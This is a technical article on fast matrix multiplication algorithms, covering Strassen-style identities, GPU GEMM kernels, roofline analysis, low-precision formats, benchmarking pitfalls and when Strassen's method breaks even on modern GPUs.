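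Li's exposition leads to much smaller numbers, with a caveat. Li traces OpenAI's improvement to one new technique, which solves a problem that Strassen ran into in 1987. Strassen had found a calculation that needs few multiplications and contains two sets of products with the same outputs. The outputs form a row in one set and a column in the other, so he could not merge the two sets into one larger matrix product. He separated them instead, which lost part of the saving, and reached an exponent of 2.479. Li's "untwisting lemma" shows how to merge them when there are many copies. Applied to Strassen's calculation, it gives an exponent of 2.322, which already beats every record from the Coppersmith-Winograd line.

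Li states this as a result about limits, but the proof also works with small numbers. Eight copies of the three-output version of Strassen's calculation give a method for computing 70 separate products of an 81-by-70 matrix and a 70-by-81 matrix. Each product takes 2 × 4^8 = 131,072 multiplications, compared with 81 × 70 × 81 = 459,270 for the schoolbook method. This corresponds to an exponent of about 2.71 for matrices small enough to fit on any laptop.

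The recipe is only approximate, because it contains a small number λ and its answer is exact only in the limit as λ approaches zero. It also divides by at least the eighth power of λ. With λ = 0.001, that division alone magnifies rounding errors by a factor of at least 10^24. The recipe can be made exact, but this requires many more copies and therefore much larger matrices.

Bini and colleagues used an approximate algorithm of this kind to reach an exponent of 2.78 in 1979, as Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026) note in *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*. Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood have since marked their own new results as flawed, but their account of earlier work explains why such algorithms are not used in practice. They write that approximate algorithms generally need unreasonable precision or have leading constants that make them impractical.

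The leading constant normally grows like v², where v is the side of the base identity. In 2024, Alman and Yu found a way to make it grow far more slowly, and for algorithms of the Coppersmith-Winograd type they avoid writing out the huge identity. They do not call their method practical. Their work predates the 9/4 result, so whether it would reduce the constant of a 9/4 algorithm is an open question.

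### Base identities small enough to use

Researchers who want usable algorithms look for exact base identities with small sides. Kauers and colleagues mention that Victor Pan, who found some of the best ones, once set the limit for practical algorithms at n = 10^20, which they call generous. Pass's recipe exceeds that limit by at least 200 orders of magnitude. The identities in the following table are well within it.

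| Base identity | Block products | Schoolbook | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen (1969), 2 × 2 | 7 | 8 | 2.807 |
| Smirnov (2022), 4 × 4 times 4 × 9 | 104 | 144 | 2.804 |
| 12 × 12, from smaller identities | 1,040 | 1,728 | 2.796 |
| Pan (1978), 70 × 70 | 143,640 | 343,000 | 2.795 |
| 4 × 4, 2025 and 2026 versions | 48 | 64 | 2.792 |
| Schwartz and Zwecher, 44 × 44 | about 36,100 | 85,184 | 2.773 |

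Pan's method, trilinear aggregation, groups many of the required products so that one multiplication serves several, then subtracts the unwanted terms. Schwartz and Zwecher improved one of his schemes by handling some of the block products together. According to Kauers and colleagues, their algorithm has the best exponent of any exact algorithm with a base side below 1,000. Alexey Smirnov finds identities for rectangular blocks. The table includes one of them, which an online catalogue lists under *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*.

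In the almost fifty years since Pan's identity, the best exponent for matrices of usable size has fallen only from 2.795 to 2.773, while the best theoretical exponent has fallen to 9/4, or 2.25.

A lower exponent in this table does not guarantee a better algorithm, because the leading constants differ. In Alman and Yu's example, the 12-by-12 identity has an exponent only about 0.01 below Strassen's, and by their rule of thumb its leading constant is 36 times as large. It would then be faster than Strassen's method only for matrices with more than 4 × 10^155 rows.

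The rule of thumb can be far too pessimistic. Pan's 70-by-70 identity has so many repeated patterns that Hadas and Schwartz reduced its leading constant to 2, the same as for the schoolbook method. Their change increased the lower-order terms, which matter for matrices of moderate size.

The 4-by-4 identity is the most promising for ordinary matrices. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 additions, subtractions or scalings. It works in any number system that allows division by 2. Its leading constant is 7⅜, compared with 7 for Strassen's original method. Rewriting the matrices in a different basis before and after the calculation reduces the 7⅜ to 5⅔.

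With these numbers, the crossover sizes are small enough to occur in practice. Counting only the leading terms, Strassen's original method needs fewer operations than the schoolbook method from n = 667. The 4-by-4 identity does so from about n = 540 with the constant of 7⅜, and from about n = 150 with 5⅔. At n = 16,384, which is 4^7, the version with 5⅔ needs 5⅔ × 48^7 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^12. The schoolbook method needs 8.8 × 10^12, which is 2.6 times as many, and Strassen's needs 4.7 × 10^12.

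This 2.6-fold saving in operations does not depend on the 9/4 theorem. It assumes that a program applies the identity recursively through seven levels, down to single numbers.

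## Finding the speed to beat: how GPUs multiply matrices

The 4-by-4 identity's saving at n = 16,384 depends on multiplying single numbers, which GPUs do relatively slowly. Most of their speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices directly. In *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026) measured about 1,518 trillion operations a second for a matrix product of this size on the tensor cores of a B200, one of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. The chip's ordinary circuits can do at most 75 trillion a second in 32-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's Blackwell datasheet (2025). At that rate, running the 4-by-4 algorithm on the ordinary circuits would take nearly eight times as long as running the schoolbook method on the tensor cores.

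A practical version would therefore stop splitting while the blocks are still large and use the tensor cores to multiply them. The standard library routine for dense matrix products, GEMM (general matrix multiply), is already highly tuned for that job. A new algorithm has to beat GEMM, and it will probably also call GEMM to multiply its blocks.

### Inside the standard kernel

A B200 has 148 streaming multiprocessors, each with four tensor cores and a small amount of fast memory. The matrices are stored in the GPU's main memory, which is far larger and slower. Most of the work in designing a GEMM kernel goes into keeping the tensor cores supplied with numbers from main memory.

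The kernel first cuts the output matrix into tiles, which are blocks small enough to fit in the fast on-chip memory. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* lists 256 by 128 entries as one of the two most efficient tile sizes. At that size, an 8,192-by-8,192 output has 32 × 64 = 2,048 tiles. The multiprocessors work on different tiles at the same time and take new ones as they finish.

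To compute one tile, a multiprocessor needs 256 complete rows of the first matrix and 128 columns of the second. With 16-bit numbers, these two strips take up 6.3 million bytes, far more than the multiprocessor can hold, so the kernel copies them in short pieces. If each piece covers 64 positions along its strip, a pair of pieces, one from each strip, takes about 49,000 bytes, and the multiprocessor works through 128 pairs.

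The tensor cores multiply each pair of pieces and add the result to running totals, one for each of the 32,768 entries in the tile. The totals are usually 32-bit numbers, even when the inputs have 16 bits or fewer. They stay on the chip until the last pair is done. Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, keep them in registers, the small stores closest to the arithmetic circuits. Blackwell GPUs have a separate tensor memory for them, with 256 kilobytes in each multiprocessor.

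To save time, the kernel copies data during the arithmetic. While the tensor cores multiply one pair of pieces, the kernel loads the next pair into a second buffer. NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA* describes Hopper kernels in which some groups of threads only load data and others run the tensor cores. In one design, two of the groups that run the tensor cores take turns, so that one stores its finished tile while the other multiplies.

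The kernel writes each finished tile to main memory once. Before doing so, it can apply the network's next operation, such as replacing negative entries with zero, while the numbers are still on the chip. Engineers call this fusion. Without it, a separate kernel has to read the 134-million-byte output back from main memory and write it again, which takes at least 0.034 milliseconds on a B200. For an algorithm that cannot fuse the next operation, this adds about 5% to the multiplication time.

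None of these steps reduces the amount of arithmetic. Cutting the matrices into blocks only changes the order of the multiplications and additions. Unlike Strassen's method, the kernel computes every block product, so it still performs all 2n³ operations, or 1.1 × 10^12 at n = 8,192.

Blocking greatly reduces data movement. If the kernel fetched both numbers from main memory for every multiplication, it would move 2.2 trillion bytes at n = 8,192, which would take a B200 about 275 milliseconds. With 256-by-128 tiles, each number fetched from the first matrix is used in 128 multiplications, and each number fetched from the second is used in 256. This cuts the total to 12.9 billion bytes, or 1.6 milliseconds. That is still too slow, because the tensor cores could do the arithmetic in 0.49 milliseconds. Kernels therefore process neighboring tiles at about the same time. These tiles need many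 of the same rows and columns, so most reads come from a cache on the chip instead of main memory. In the ideal case, each of the three matrices moves to or from main memory only once, for a total of 403 million bytes.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

The arithmetic intensity of a computation is the number of arithmetic operations it does per byte moved to or from the GPU's main memory. To multiply two n × n matrices in 16-bit arithmetic, an ideal kernel does 2n³ operations and moves three matrices of 2n² bytes each. Its intensity is therefore 2n³/(6n²), or n/3, which is about 2,730 operations per byte at n = 8,192.

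Whether that intensity is high or low depends on the chip. Dividing the chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives how many operations it can do in the time it takes to move one byte. A kernel with a higher intensity than this is compute-bound, so the rate of arithmetic limits its speed. A kernel with a lower intensity is memory-bound, and the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

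NVIDIA's HGX specifications list 36 petaflops for eight B200s in 16-bit arithmetic, where a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. That figure assumes sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip half of the entries because they are zero. Dense matrices get half the rate, or 2.25 petaflops per GPU. For the newer Rubin GPU, now in full production, NVIDIA gives dense figures. The bandwidths come from NVIDIA's DGX B200 page and, for the H100, from its article on the Blackwell Ultra.

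| GPU | 16-bit peak, dense | 8-bit peak, dense | 4-bit peak, dense | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops | none | 3.35 TB/s | about 300 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25 petaflops | 4.5 petaflops | 9 petaflops | 8 TB/s | 281 |
| Rubin | 4 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 19.2 TB/s | 208 |

Multiplying two square matrices with n = 8,192 takes 2,730 operations per byte moved, nearly ten times the B200's ratio of 281 and 13 times Rubin's. On a B200, the arithmetic takes at least 0.49 milliseconds and the data movement at least 0.05. Large square products are therefore compute-bound, and they are the case where an algorithm with fewer operations could save time.

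Engineers often show this comparison as a graph, the roofline model. As kathsucurry (2025) describes it in a blog tutorial, the horizontal axis gives the intensity and the vertical axis the achievable speed. The formula behind it is short:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (intensity × memory bandwidth).

Speed rises with intensity until it reaches the peak rate, then stays flat. For products of square 16-bit matrices, it reaches the peak at about n = 840 on a B200 and n = 625 on Rubin. Below those sizes, a method that uses fewer operations but moves the same amount of data saves no time.

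Many products in AI fall on the sloping part even though one of their matrices is huge. Multiplying a 16,384-by-16,384 weight matrix by an input with 128 columns has an intensity of only 126. On a B200, moving the data takes at least 0.068 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.031. If a new algorithm halved the operations, the product would still take at least 0.068 milliseconds. The extreme case is a matrix times a single column, which is close to what happens when a model generates text for one user. According to NVIDIA's guide, this product has an intensity below 1 and is always memory-bound.

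The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs can fall well short of it because of work that grows only as n². *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) describes a method for computing very precise products out of several low-precision GEMMs. The method has to convert and combine matrices before and after the GEMMs, and that work grows as n². On a B200 at n = 8,192, the GEMMs do nearly all of the arithmetic but take only 49% to 56% of the total time. At n = 32,768, they take at least three quarters. The extra additions in a Strassen-style algorithm also grow as n² at each level, so an operation count can understate the time they take.

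### The software in use

Programmers rarely write GEMM kernels from scratch. Most matrix multiplications in AI use cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that is free to use but closed-source. PyTorch, the most common framework for training neural networks, usually calls cuBLAS to multiply two matrices. The library contains many kernels with different tile sizes and uses a rule of thumb to choose one based on the shape of the matrices.

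CUTLASS is NVIDIA's open collection of C++ building blocks for writing kernels that cuBLAS does not offer, such as one with an unusual fused operation. According to Yadav and colleagues, it underlies vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two widely used systems for running language models. OpenAI's Triton serves a similar purpose but takes less effort, because users write kernels in a form of Python and a compiler handles details such as the use of tensor cores. DeepGEMM, a small open library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, computes the kind of 8-bit matrix products that DeepSeek's models use.

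Triton is convenient but gives up some speed. In tests by Yadav and colleagues, a 53-line Triton kernel reached 62% to 101% of cuBLAS's speed across three GPUs, and only 62% to 70% on the B200. A plain kernel that didn't use tensor cores was 64 to 217 times slower than cuBLAS. Comparing Strassen's method with the schoolbook method in plain GPU code can therefore be misleading, because Strassen's can win while both are more than fifty times slower than cuBLAS, the routine that everyone uses.

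### How close GEMM comes to the peak

Yadav and colleagues timed square products in BF16, the 16-bit format most common in AI.

| n | cuBLAS on B200 (trillion operations a second) | Share of the 2,250 trillion peak | Triton on B200 | cuBLAS on H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,519 | 67% | 1,067 | 533 |
| 8,192 | 1,672 | 74% | 1,033 | 509 |
| 12,288 | 1,557 | 69% | 1,002 | 490 |
| 16,384 | 1,518 | 67% | 1,012 | 450 |

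The B200 takes 0.66 milliseconds at n = 8,192 and 5.8 milliseconds at n = 16,384. The H100 NVL is a version of the H100 limited to only 400 watts, so its speeds should not be divided by the standard H100's peak.

*EmuGEMM* (2026) reports kernels for 8-bit integers that reach 83% of peak on a Hopper GPU and 81% on a B200. They are about 1.1 times as fast as the corresponding cuBLAS routine, so cuBLAS reaches roughly 75% of peak on both. The shares are lower for 4-bit numbers. In NVIDIA's article on cuBLAS 12.9, the fastest 4-bit product on a GB200 runs at 6,787 trillion operations a second, which is 68% of the dense peak of 10,000 trillion per GPU that NVIDIA gives for that system. On the newer B300, *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* reports 48% at n = 8,192 and 52% at n = 16,384.

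The speeds in the table are probably higher than the GPU can sustain. Yadav and colleagues timed 50 runs after 10 warm-up runs, which takes about 40 milliseconds at n = 8,192. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that kernels on a B200 run 13% to 21% faster than their steady speed for the first few hundred milliseconds after the chip has been idle, because the chip can briefly exceed its power limit. If this effect raised the speeds in the table by the same percentage, the sustained speed at n = 8,192 is 61% to 66% of peak, and the product takes 0.74 to 0.80 milliseconds.

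The chip runs at two thirds of its peak speed mainly because it has to slow its clock to stay within its power limit. Better programming could recover little of the lost speed, since Liu and colleagues report that the tensor cores are already busy in about 95% of cycles for large products. In an 8-bit product at n = 8,192, the best cuBLAS kernel uses 403 millijoules of energy. At 1,000 watts this takes 0.40 milliseconds, which corresponds to 61% of the 8-bit peak. The kernel needs 482,000 clock cycles, so the clock runs at about 1.2 gigahertz, while Yadav and colleagues list 1.965 gigahertz for the chip.

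When power is the limit, running time depends on energy more than on the number of cycles. Copying data uses energy even when it overlaps entirely with the arithmetic. In PyTorch's default kernel for this product, such copying uses 17.9% of the energy. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of their own kernel, each with one feature removed. The version with the fewest cycles was the slowest because it used the most energy.

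A Strassen-style algorithm would use less energy on multiplications, but some of the energy saved would go to additional copying. Engineers used to assume that copying didn't slow the computation if it overlapped with arithmetic, but they cannot assume that under a power limit.

Liu and colleagues also estimated the highest speed that a kernel doing all 2n³ operations could reach within the power limit. On a B200, across 60 matrix shapes from the Qwen3 language models, the best cuBLAS kernels reach 86.3% of that speed and their own kernels reach 90.5%. Even a perfect kernel for the standard method would therefore be only about 16% faster than cuBLAS. This limit doesn't apply to algorithms that use fewer operations, which is a good reason to try one.

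### How the standard method has become faster

The largest recent gains in speed came from using shorter numbers. A tensor core can multiply more 8-bit numbers than 16-bit numbers in the same time, and each 8-bit number takes half the space in memory. On a B200, the peak speed for dense matrices doubles from 16 to 8 bits and doubles again from 8 to 4.

The usual 4-bit floating-point format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Weights in a neural network are often much smaller than 0.5 and would all round to zero. Block scaling prevents this by giving each small group of numbers a shared multiplier. For example, if the largest number in a group is 0.012, the multiplier is 0.002 and the program stores 0.012 as 6. An entry of 0.0063 in the same group becomes 3.15, which rounds to 3 and represents 0.006.

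NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, divides a matrix into groups of 16 numbers. Each group shares an 8-bit multiplier, and the whole matrix has one more, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per number. A common 8-bit format, MXFP8, uses groups of 32. The tensor cores of Blackwell GPUs apply the multipliers themselves, so a kernel doesn't need a separate pass over the data. Whether the coarser rounding does harm depends on the model and how engineers use the format.

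Using fewer bits per number makes products much faster in measurements. On Hopper, NVIDIA's cuBLAS article reports that 8-bit products with various scaling schemes are up to 1.75 times as fast as 16-bit ones, and at least 1.25 times as fast in all but one case. On a B200 at n = 8,192, the 8-bit product takes 0.40 milliseconds in tests by Liu and colleagues. The 16-bit product takes 0.66 milliseconds in tests by Yadav and colleagues, or 0.74 to 0.80 after the correction for short runs, so the 8-bit product is between 1.6 and 2.0 times as fast. On Blackwell GPUs, 4-bit products are up to 2.3 times as fast as 8-bit ones. By comparison, one level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications, so it could make a product at most 1.14 times as fast.

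NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, widens this gap. Its peak speed is 1.8 times the B200's for 16-bit numbers and 3.9 times the B200's for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. On Rubin, an algorithm that works only with 16-bit numbers would have to do 4.4 times fewer operations than the standard method to match that method's speed in 8 bits. Strassen's method would need about 11 levels of recursion to do that, even if its additions took no time.

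Tuning has brought smaller gains. Since the rule of thumb in cuBLAS sometimes picks a poor kernel, a program can time all the available ones and keep the fastest. In the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, a full search improved on PyTorch's default choice by an average of 10% on an H100 NVL and 9% on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, but by only 1.3% on a B200. For one set of 15 shapes on the B200, a search of 13 to 63 minutes gained 1.2%.

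To get further, Liu and colleagues had to write new kernels. On a B200, they use a tile of up to 256 by 480 entries for 8-bit numbers, nearly twice as wide as the usual 256 by 256, so each number copied to a multiprocessor is used in more multiplications. They also assign the tiles so that less data crosses between the two halves of the chip. Experts now spend months on this problem to gain a few percentage points. The new kernels are 4.9% faster than the best cuBLAS kernels on a B200 and 6.6% faster on an H100 NVL. They are 8.6% and 5.1% faster than DeepGEMM on the same two chips.

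Since 2025, AI systems have also written kernels. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a language model trained to write kernels for 16-bit matrix products. Its developers first trained it on a broad range of GPU programs, including about 1,000 kernels from established libraries, and rewarded it according to how much faster its versions ran. They then trained it only on matrix products. The model also received measurements from NVIDIA's profiling tool, such as memory throughput, that help indicate why a kernel is slow. According to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), the model's kernels were faster than cuBLAS on the products the developers tested.

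Another system, *CUDA Agent* (2026), uses similar training but lets the model write, run and profile its code over many steps. The survey reports that CUDA Agent's kernels ran faster than PyTorch's default execution on 99% of the problems in the first level of KernelBench, a standard test for such systems. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to tune a matrix multiplication kernel for its Gemini models.

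The gains are much smaller, or absent, where human experts have already done the most work. *AdaExplore* (April 2026) tested an AI system on several operations. For RMSNorm, a simple step that rescales the numbers between two layers, the best generated kernel was 1.75 times as fast as one by human experts. For GEMM, the best kernel reached only 0.42 times the speed of cuBLAS, which the paper attributes to decades of human optimization. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so this result is a poor guide to what they could write now. But if AI systems do produce faster GEMM kernels, a new algorithm will have a higher speed to beat.

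### Ways to flatter a new algorithm

A new method looks better when it is compared with a slow version of the old one. If its real advantage is only a few percent, the choice of baseline can decide whether it shows any advantage at all. On the H100 NVL, the kernels by Liu and colleagues are 17.4% faster than PyTorch's default and 6.6% faster than the best kernel in cuBLAS. Both numbers are correct, but a report could mislead readers by quoting only the first. The difference is even larger for the RMSNorm kernel in *AdaExplore*, which is 7.2 times as fast as the plain PyTorch version and 1.75 times as fast as the expert one. KernelBench scores measured against PyTorch can exaggerate speedups in the same way.

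A comparison also has to use the same precision on both sides, or at least reach the same accuracy. Suppose a new algorithm beats the standard method using 32-bit numbers on the B200's ordinary circuits. Those circuits peak at 75 trillion operations a second, a thirtieth of the peak for 16-bit numbers on the tensor cores, so the algorithm wouldn't speed up a model that runs in 16 bits. NVIDIA's headline figure for 4-bit products, 4.6 times the speed of 8-bit ones, compares a GB200 with an older H200, so part of the gain comes from the newer chip. *EmuGEMM* contains a fairer test. Its kernels combine several 8-bit integer products to imitate a more precise format. At comparable accuracy, they run 1.4 times as fast as the cuBLAS routine for that format on Hopper and 1.7 times as fast on Blackwell.

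The choice of matrix sizes can also make a speed comparison misleading, because the speed of a GEMM kernel changes abruptly with size. NVIDIA's guide gives an example for the A100, an older GPU with 108 multiprocessors. A kernel with 256-by-128 tiles computes an output of 2,304 by 1,536 entries in exactly 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor. If the output is only eight columns wider, it needs 117 tiles. The last nine wait for a second round, in which 99 multiprocessors are idle, and the product takes about twice as long. A competing kernel with slightly different tiles could look nearly twice as fast at 1,544 columns and no faster at 1,536. A test at a single size is therefore weak evidence, and a good test uses the sizes that occur in actual models.

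How cuBLAS compares with alternatives can also depend on the number format and the chip. On the RTX PRO 6000, Yadav and colleagues found that Triton was 22% faster than cuBLAS for products in FP16, but about equal for large matrices in BF16, the other common 16-bit format. They suspected that NVIDIA had not yet tuned cuBLAS for FP16 on that chip.

Even with the right baseline, a short test can make the slower kernel look faster. A B200 runs faster for the first few hundred milliseconds, and this extra speed is larger than the gain most new kernels offer. Liu and colleagues note that short tests can favor kernels that fall behind once the power limit takes effect, so they run each kernel for three seconds and discard the first second. The numbers in the matrices also matter, because they affect how much power a kernel draws. A test on matrices full of zeros would give a speed that no real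 model reaches.

Finally, a gain on one chip can disappear on the next. NVIDIA's HGX specifications list 72,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second for eight B200s and 3,000 trillion for eight of the newer B300s, while the 8-bit floating-point rate is the same for both. An integer algorithm tuned for the B200 would therefore have a peak rate 24 times lower on the B300.

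## Testing a Strassen-style algorithm against the standard kernel

Most attempts to beat GEMM with fewer operations use Strassen's 1969 method or a close variant. In 2026 tests, such kernels ran up to 23% faster than standard ones on NVIDIA's H20, a Hopper GPU with a much lower arithmetic rate than the H100. On the H100, a similar kernel was 11% to 21% slower. The main reason is that Strassen's method saves multiplications but moves more data, and the H100 can do far more arithmetic than the H20 in the time it takes to move a byte.

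### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's identity multiplies two matrices X and Y by dividing each into four equal blocks. X₁₁ and X₁₂ are the top left and top right blocks of X, with X₂₁ and X₂₂ below them. Y and the result, Z, have the same layout. The ordinary method computes each block of Z from two block products, such as Z₁₂ = X₁₁Y₁₂ + X₁₂Y₂₂, so it needs eight block products in total, while Strassen's identity needs seven.

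| Block product | Output blocks that use it |
|---|---|
| M₁ = (X₁₁ + X₂₂)(Y₁₁ + Y₂₂) | +Z₁₁, +Z₂₂ |
| M₂ = (X₂₁ + X₂₂)Y₁₁ | +Z₂₁, −Z₂₂ |
| M₃ = X₁₁(Y₁₂ − Y₂₂) | +Z₁₂, +Z₂₂ |
| M₄ = X₂₂(Y₂₁ − Y₁₁) | +Z₁₁, +Z₂₁ |
| M₅ = (X₁₁ + X₁₂)Y₂₂ | −Z₁₁, +Z₁₂ |
| M₆ = (X₂₁ − X₁₁)(Y₁₁ + Y₁₂) | +Z₂₂ |
| M₇ = (X₁₂ − X₂₂)(Y₂₁ + Y₂₂) | +Z₁₁ |

A plus sign means that the program adds the product to that output block, and a minus sign means that it subtracts it. Z₁₂, for example, is M₃ + M₅:

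X₁₁(Y₁₂ − Y₂₂) + (X₁₁ + X₁₂)Y₂₂ = X₁₁Y₁₂ + X₁₂Y₂₂.

The two X₁₁Y₂₂ terms cancel, which leaves the correct formula. If X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and Y has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then M₃ is 1 × (6 − 8) = −2 and M₅ is (1 + 2) × 8 = 24. Their sum, 22, is the top right entry of the product.

The identity takes five additions or subtractions to prepare the factors from X, five for those from Y and eight to assemble Z, or 18 in total. Shmuel Winograd found a variant with seven products that needs only 15 additions or subtractions because it reuses intermediate sums. For example, it computes X₂₁ + X₂₂ as one factor, subtracts X₁₁ from it to get a second, and subtracts the second from X₁₂ to get a third. The third factor contains all four blocks of X, while each factor in Strassen's version contains at most two.

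### Why programs stop after one or two levels

Each of the seven products is itself a matrix product, so a program can apply the identity again. Two levels replace 64 products of quarter-size blocks with 49, and three levels replace 512 with 343. One level leaves 87.5% of the multiplications, two leave 76.6% and three leave 67%.

If only the number of operations mattered, one level of Strassen's method would help even for small matrices. It takes 7n³/4 + 11n²/4 operations, which is fewer than the schoolbook method's 2n³ − n² for every n above 15. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) gives the same threshold, n = 16, and 13 for Winograd's variant. Strassen's method carried down to single numbers has a much higher crossover size, 667, because it wastes many additions on tiny blocks. But the paper also lists earlier implementations on ordinary processors and GPUs, which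 became faster than the standard method only at sizes between 896 and 20,000.

If one level of recursion saves time only for matrices larger than some size n₀, a second level saves time only if the half-size blocks are also larger than n₀, so the whole matrix must be larger than 2n₀. For a third level, it must be larger than 4n₀. Smaller blocks also make it harder to use the tensor cores fully, and rounding errors grow with each level. Programs therefore usually apply the identity once or twice and compute the remaining products with GEMM.

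### The break-even size on a GPU

The simplest GPU version of Strassen's method runs the 18 additions as separate kernels, each of which reads two blocks and writes one. In 16-bit arithmetic, a block has n²/4 entries of 2 bytes each, so one addition moves 3 × n²/2 = 1.5n² bytes, and all 18 move 27n² bytes.

One level saves an eighth of the 2n³ operations, or n³/4. If the GPU does F operations a second and its memory bandwidth is B bytes a second, the method breaks even when

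n³/(4F) = 27n²/B, or n = 108 × F/B.

The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so F/B is about 295 operations per byte. Break-even is therefore near n = 32,000, where each matrix takes up 2 gigabytes. Using Winograd's 15 additions lowers the factor of 108 to 90 and the break-even size to about 26,600. Nearly all weight matrices are smaller than that.

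At break-even there is no gain, and the full saving arrives slowly. Compared with the standard method, the time is

7/8 + n₀/(8n),

where n₀ is the break-even size. At twice the break-even size, the method is 6.7% faster. For very large matrices, the gain approaches the limit of 14.3% for one level.

This calculation assumes that arithmetic and memory both run at their peak rates, which they don't. On a B200, GEMM reaches only about two thirds of the peak, so less bandwidth is enough to keep up with it. Additions also fall short of the full bandwidth, which has the opposite effect. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2018) measured a program with separate additions on a V100 in 32-bit arithmetic. The program broke even at n = 7,168, whereas the formula, adjusted for 4-byte entries, gives about 3,800, which suggests that the estimate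 can be off by nearly a factor of two.

### Fusing the additions into the kernel

Doing the additions separately is wasteful because it reads the same blocks repeatedly. X₁₁, for example, appears in four of the seven products. A better program reads each piece of X once, computes all seven left factors on the chip and writes them to main memory. This reads n² entries and writes 7n²/4, which moves 5.5n² bytes at two bytes per entry. The same amount of data is moved for Y.

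*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a fused output step. Its kernel adds each block product to the output blocks while the numbers are still on the chip, instead of storing seven separate results and reading them back. Writing the output then takes 2n² bytes, so the total is 13n² bytes and break-even falls to 52 × F/B.

If Y is a weight matrix that no longer changes, the program can prepare its seven factors once and keep them. That removes another 5.5n² bytes from every later multiplication and lowers break-even to 30 × F/B. But the prepared factors take up 1.75 times as much memory as the original weights.

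| GPU | 16-bit operations per byte | Break-even, separate additions | Break-even, combined and fused | Break-even, weights also prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 37 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 1,100 |
| Rubin | 208 | 22,500 | 10,800 | 6,200 |
| B200 | 281 | 30,300 | 14,600 | 8,400 |
| H100 | 295 | 31,900 | 15,300 | 8,900 |

With prepared weights, the number of input rows no longer affects the break-even point, because the saved arithmetic and the extra data movement are both proportional to that number. Break-even depends only on the two dimensions of the weight matrix, as long as the input has enough rows for the product to be compute-bound. If the product is memory-bound, the decision rule by Zhu and colleagues immediately selects the standard GEMM, because a method that moves more data is unlikely to help.

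Huang and colleagues went further and stored no intermediate matrices in main memory. When their kernel loads a tile of one block, it also loads the matching tile of the second block and stores the sum in fast memory. After multiplying, it adds the result directly to one or two output blocks. The kernel needs no extra workspace, but it still reads more data than the ordinary method. It reads 12 blocks of X for its seven products, while the ordinary method reads eight blocks for its eight products.

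A Strassen-style algorithm also needs more registers. By the paper's formula, a thread that computes an 8-by-8 piece of the output needs 112 registers for ordinary GEMM, 128 for one level of Strassen and 160 for two, plus a few for bookkeeping. The limit is 255 per thread, but the more registers each thread uses, the fewer threads can run at the same time. Memory traffic rules out two fully fused levels on the V100. Ordinary GEMM needs tiles at least 58 entries wide to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. One level can need tiles twice as wide, and two levels can need tiles four times as wide, or about 233 entries. The widest tile in the CUTLASS version used was 128 entries.

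Fusing is harder on newer GPUs. Special hardware on Hopper and Blackwell copies tiles into shared memory, where the tensor cores read them directly. To add two tiles first, ordinary threads have to load both, compute the sum and write it back. The output step also takes up on-chip memory. A B200 kernel that stored running totals there for one product and all four output blocks, with tiles of 256 by 128 entries, would need 640 kilobytes, more than twice the tensor memory of a multiprocessor. Smaller tiles would need less memory, but the kernel would have to move more data.

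Scheduling can lose as much time as the method saves. Zhu and colleagues give the example of n = 4,096 on an H20, which has 78 multiprocessors. The seven products have 1,792 tiles, which take 23 rounds if spread evenly across the multiprocessors. If one multiprocessor has to handle all seven tiles that contribute to the same part of the output, the work takes 28 rounds, or 22% longer. Splitting these groups between multiprocessors solved that problem but scattered the memory accesses. The GPU then reached its power limit and slowed its clock from 1.80 to 1.61 gigahertz. Reordering the tiles restored the speed but used more on-chip memory.

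### Lower counts without a faster GPU kernel

Several well-known AI discoveries in this field reduced the number of multiplications needed for small matrices. These are mathematical results, and someone has to write a kernel and time it to find out whether they make the computation faster.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a system from the AI company DeepMind that searches for base identities by playing a game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the matrix product. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication and loses one point, and the game ends when every entry is zero. A shorter game therefore gives an identity with fewer multiplications.

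AlphaTensor's most famous algorithm multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for two levels of Strassen. But it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it cannot multiply the weights of a neural network. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76.

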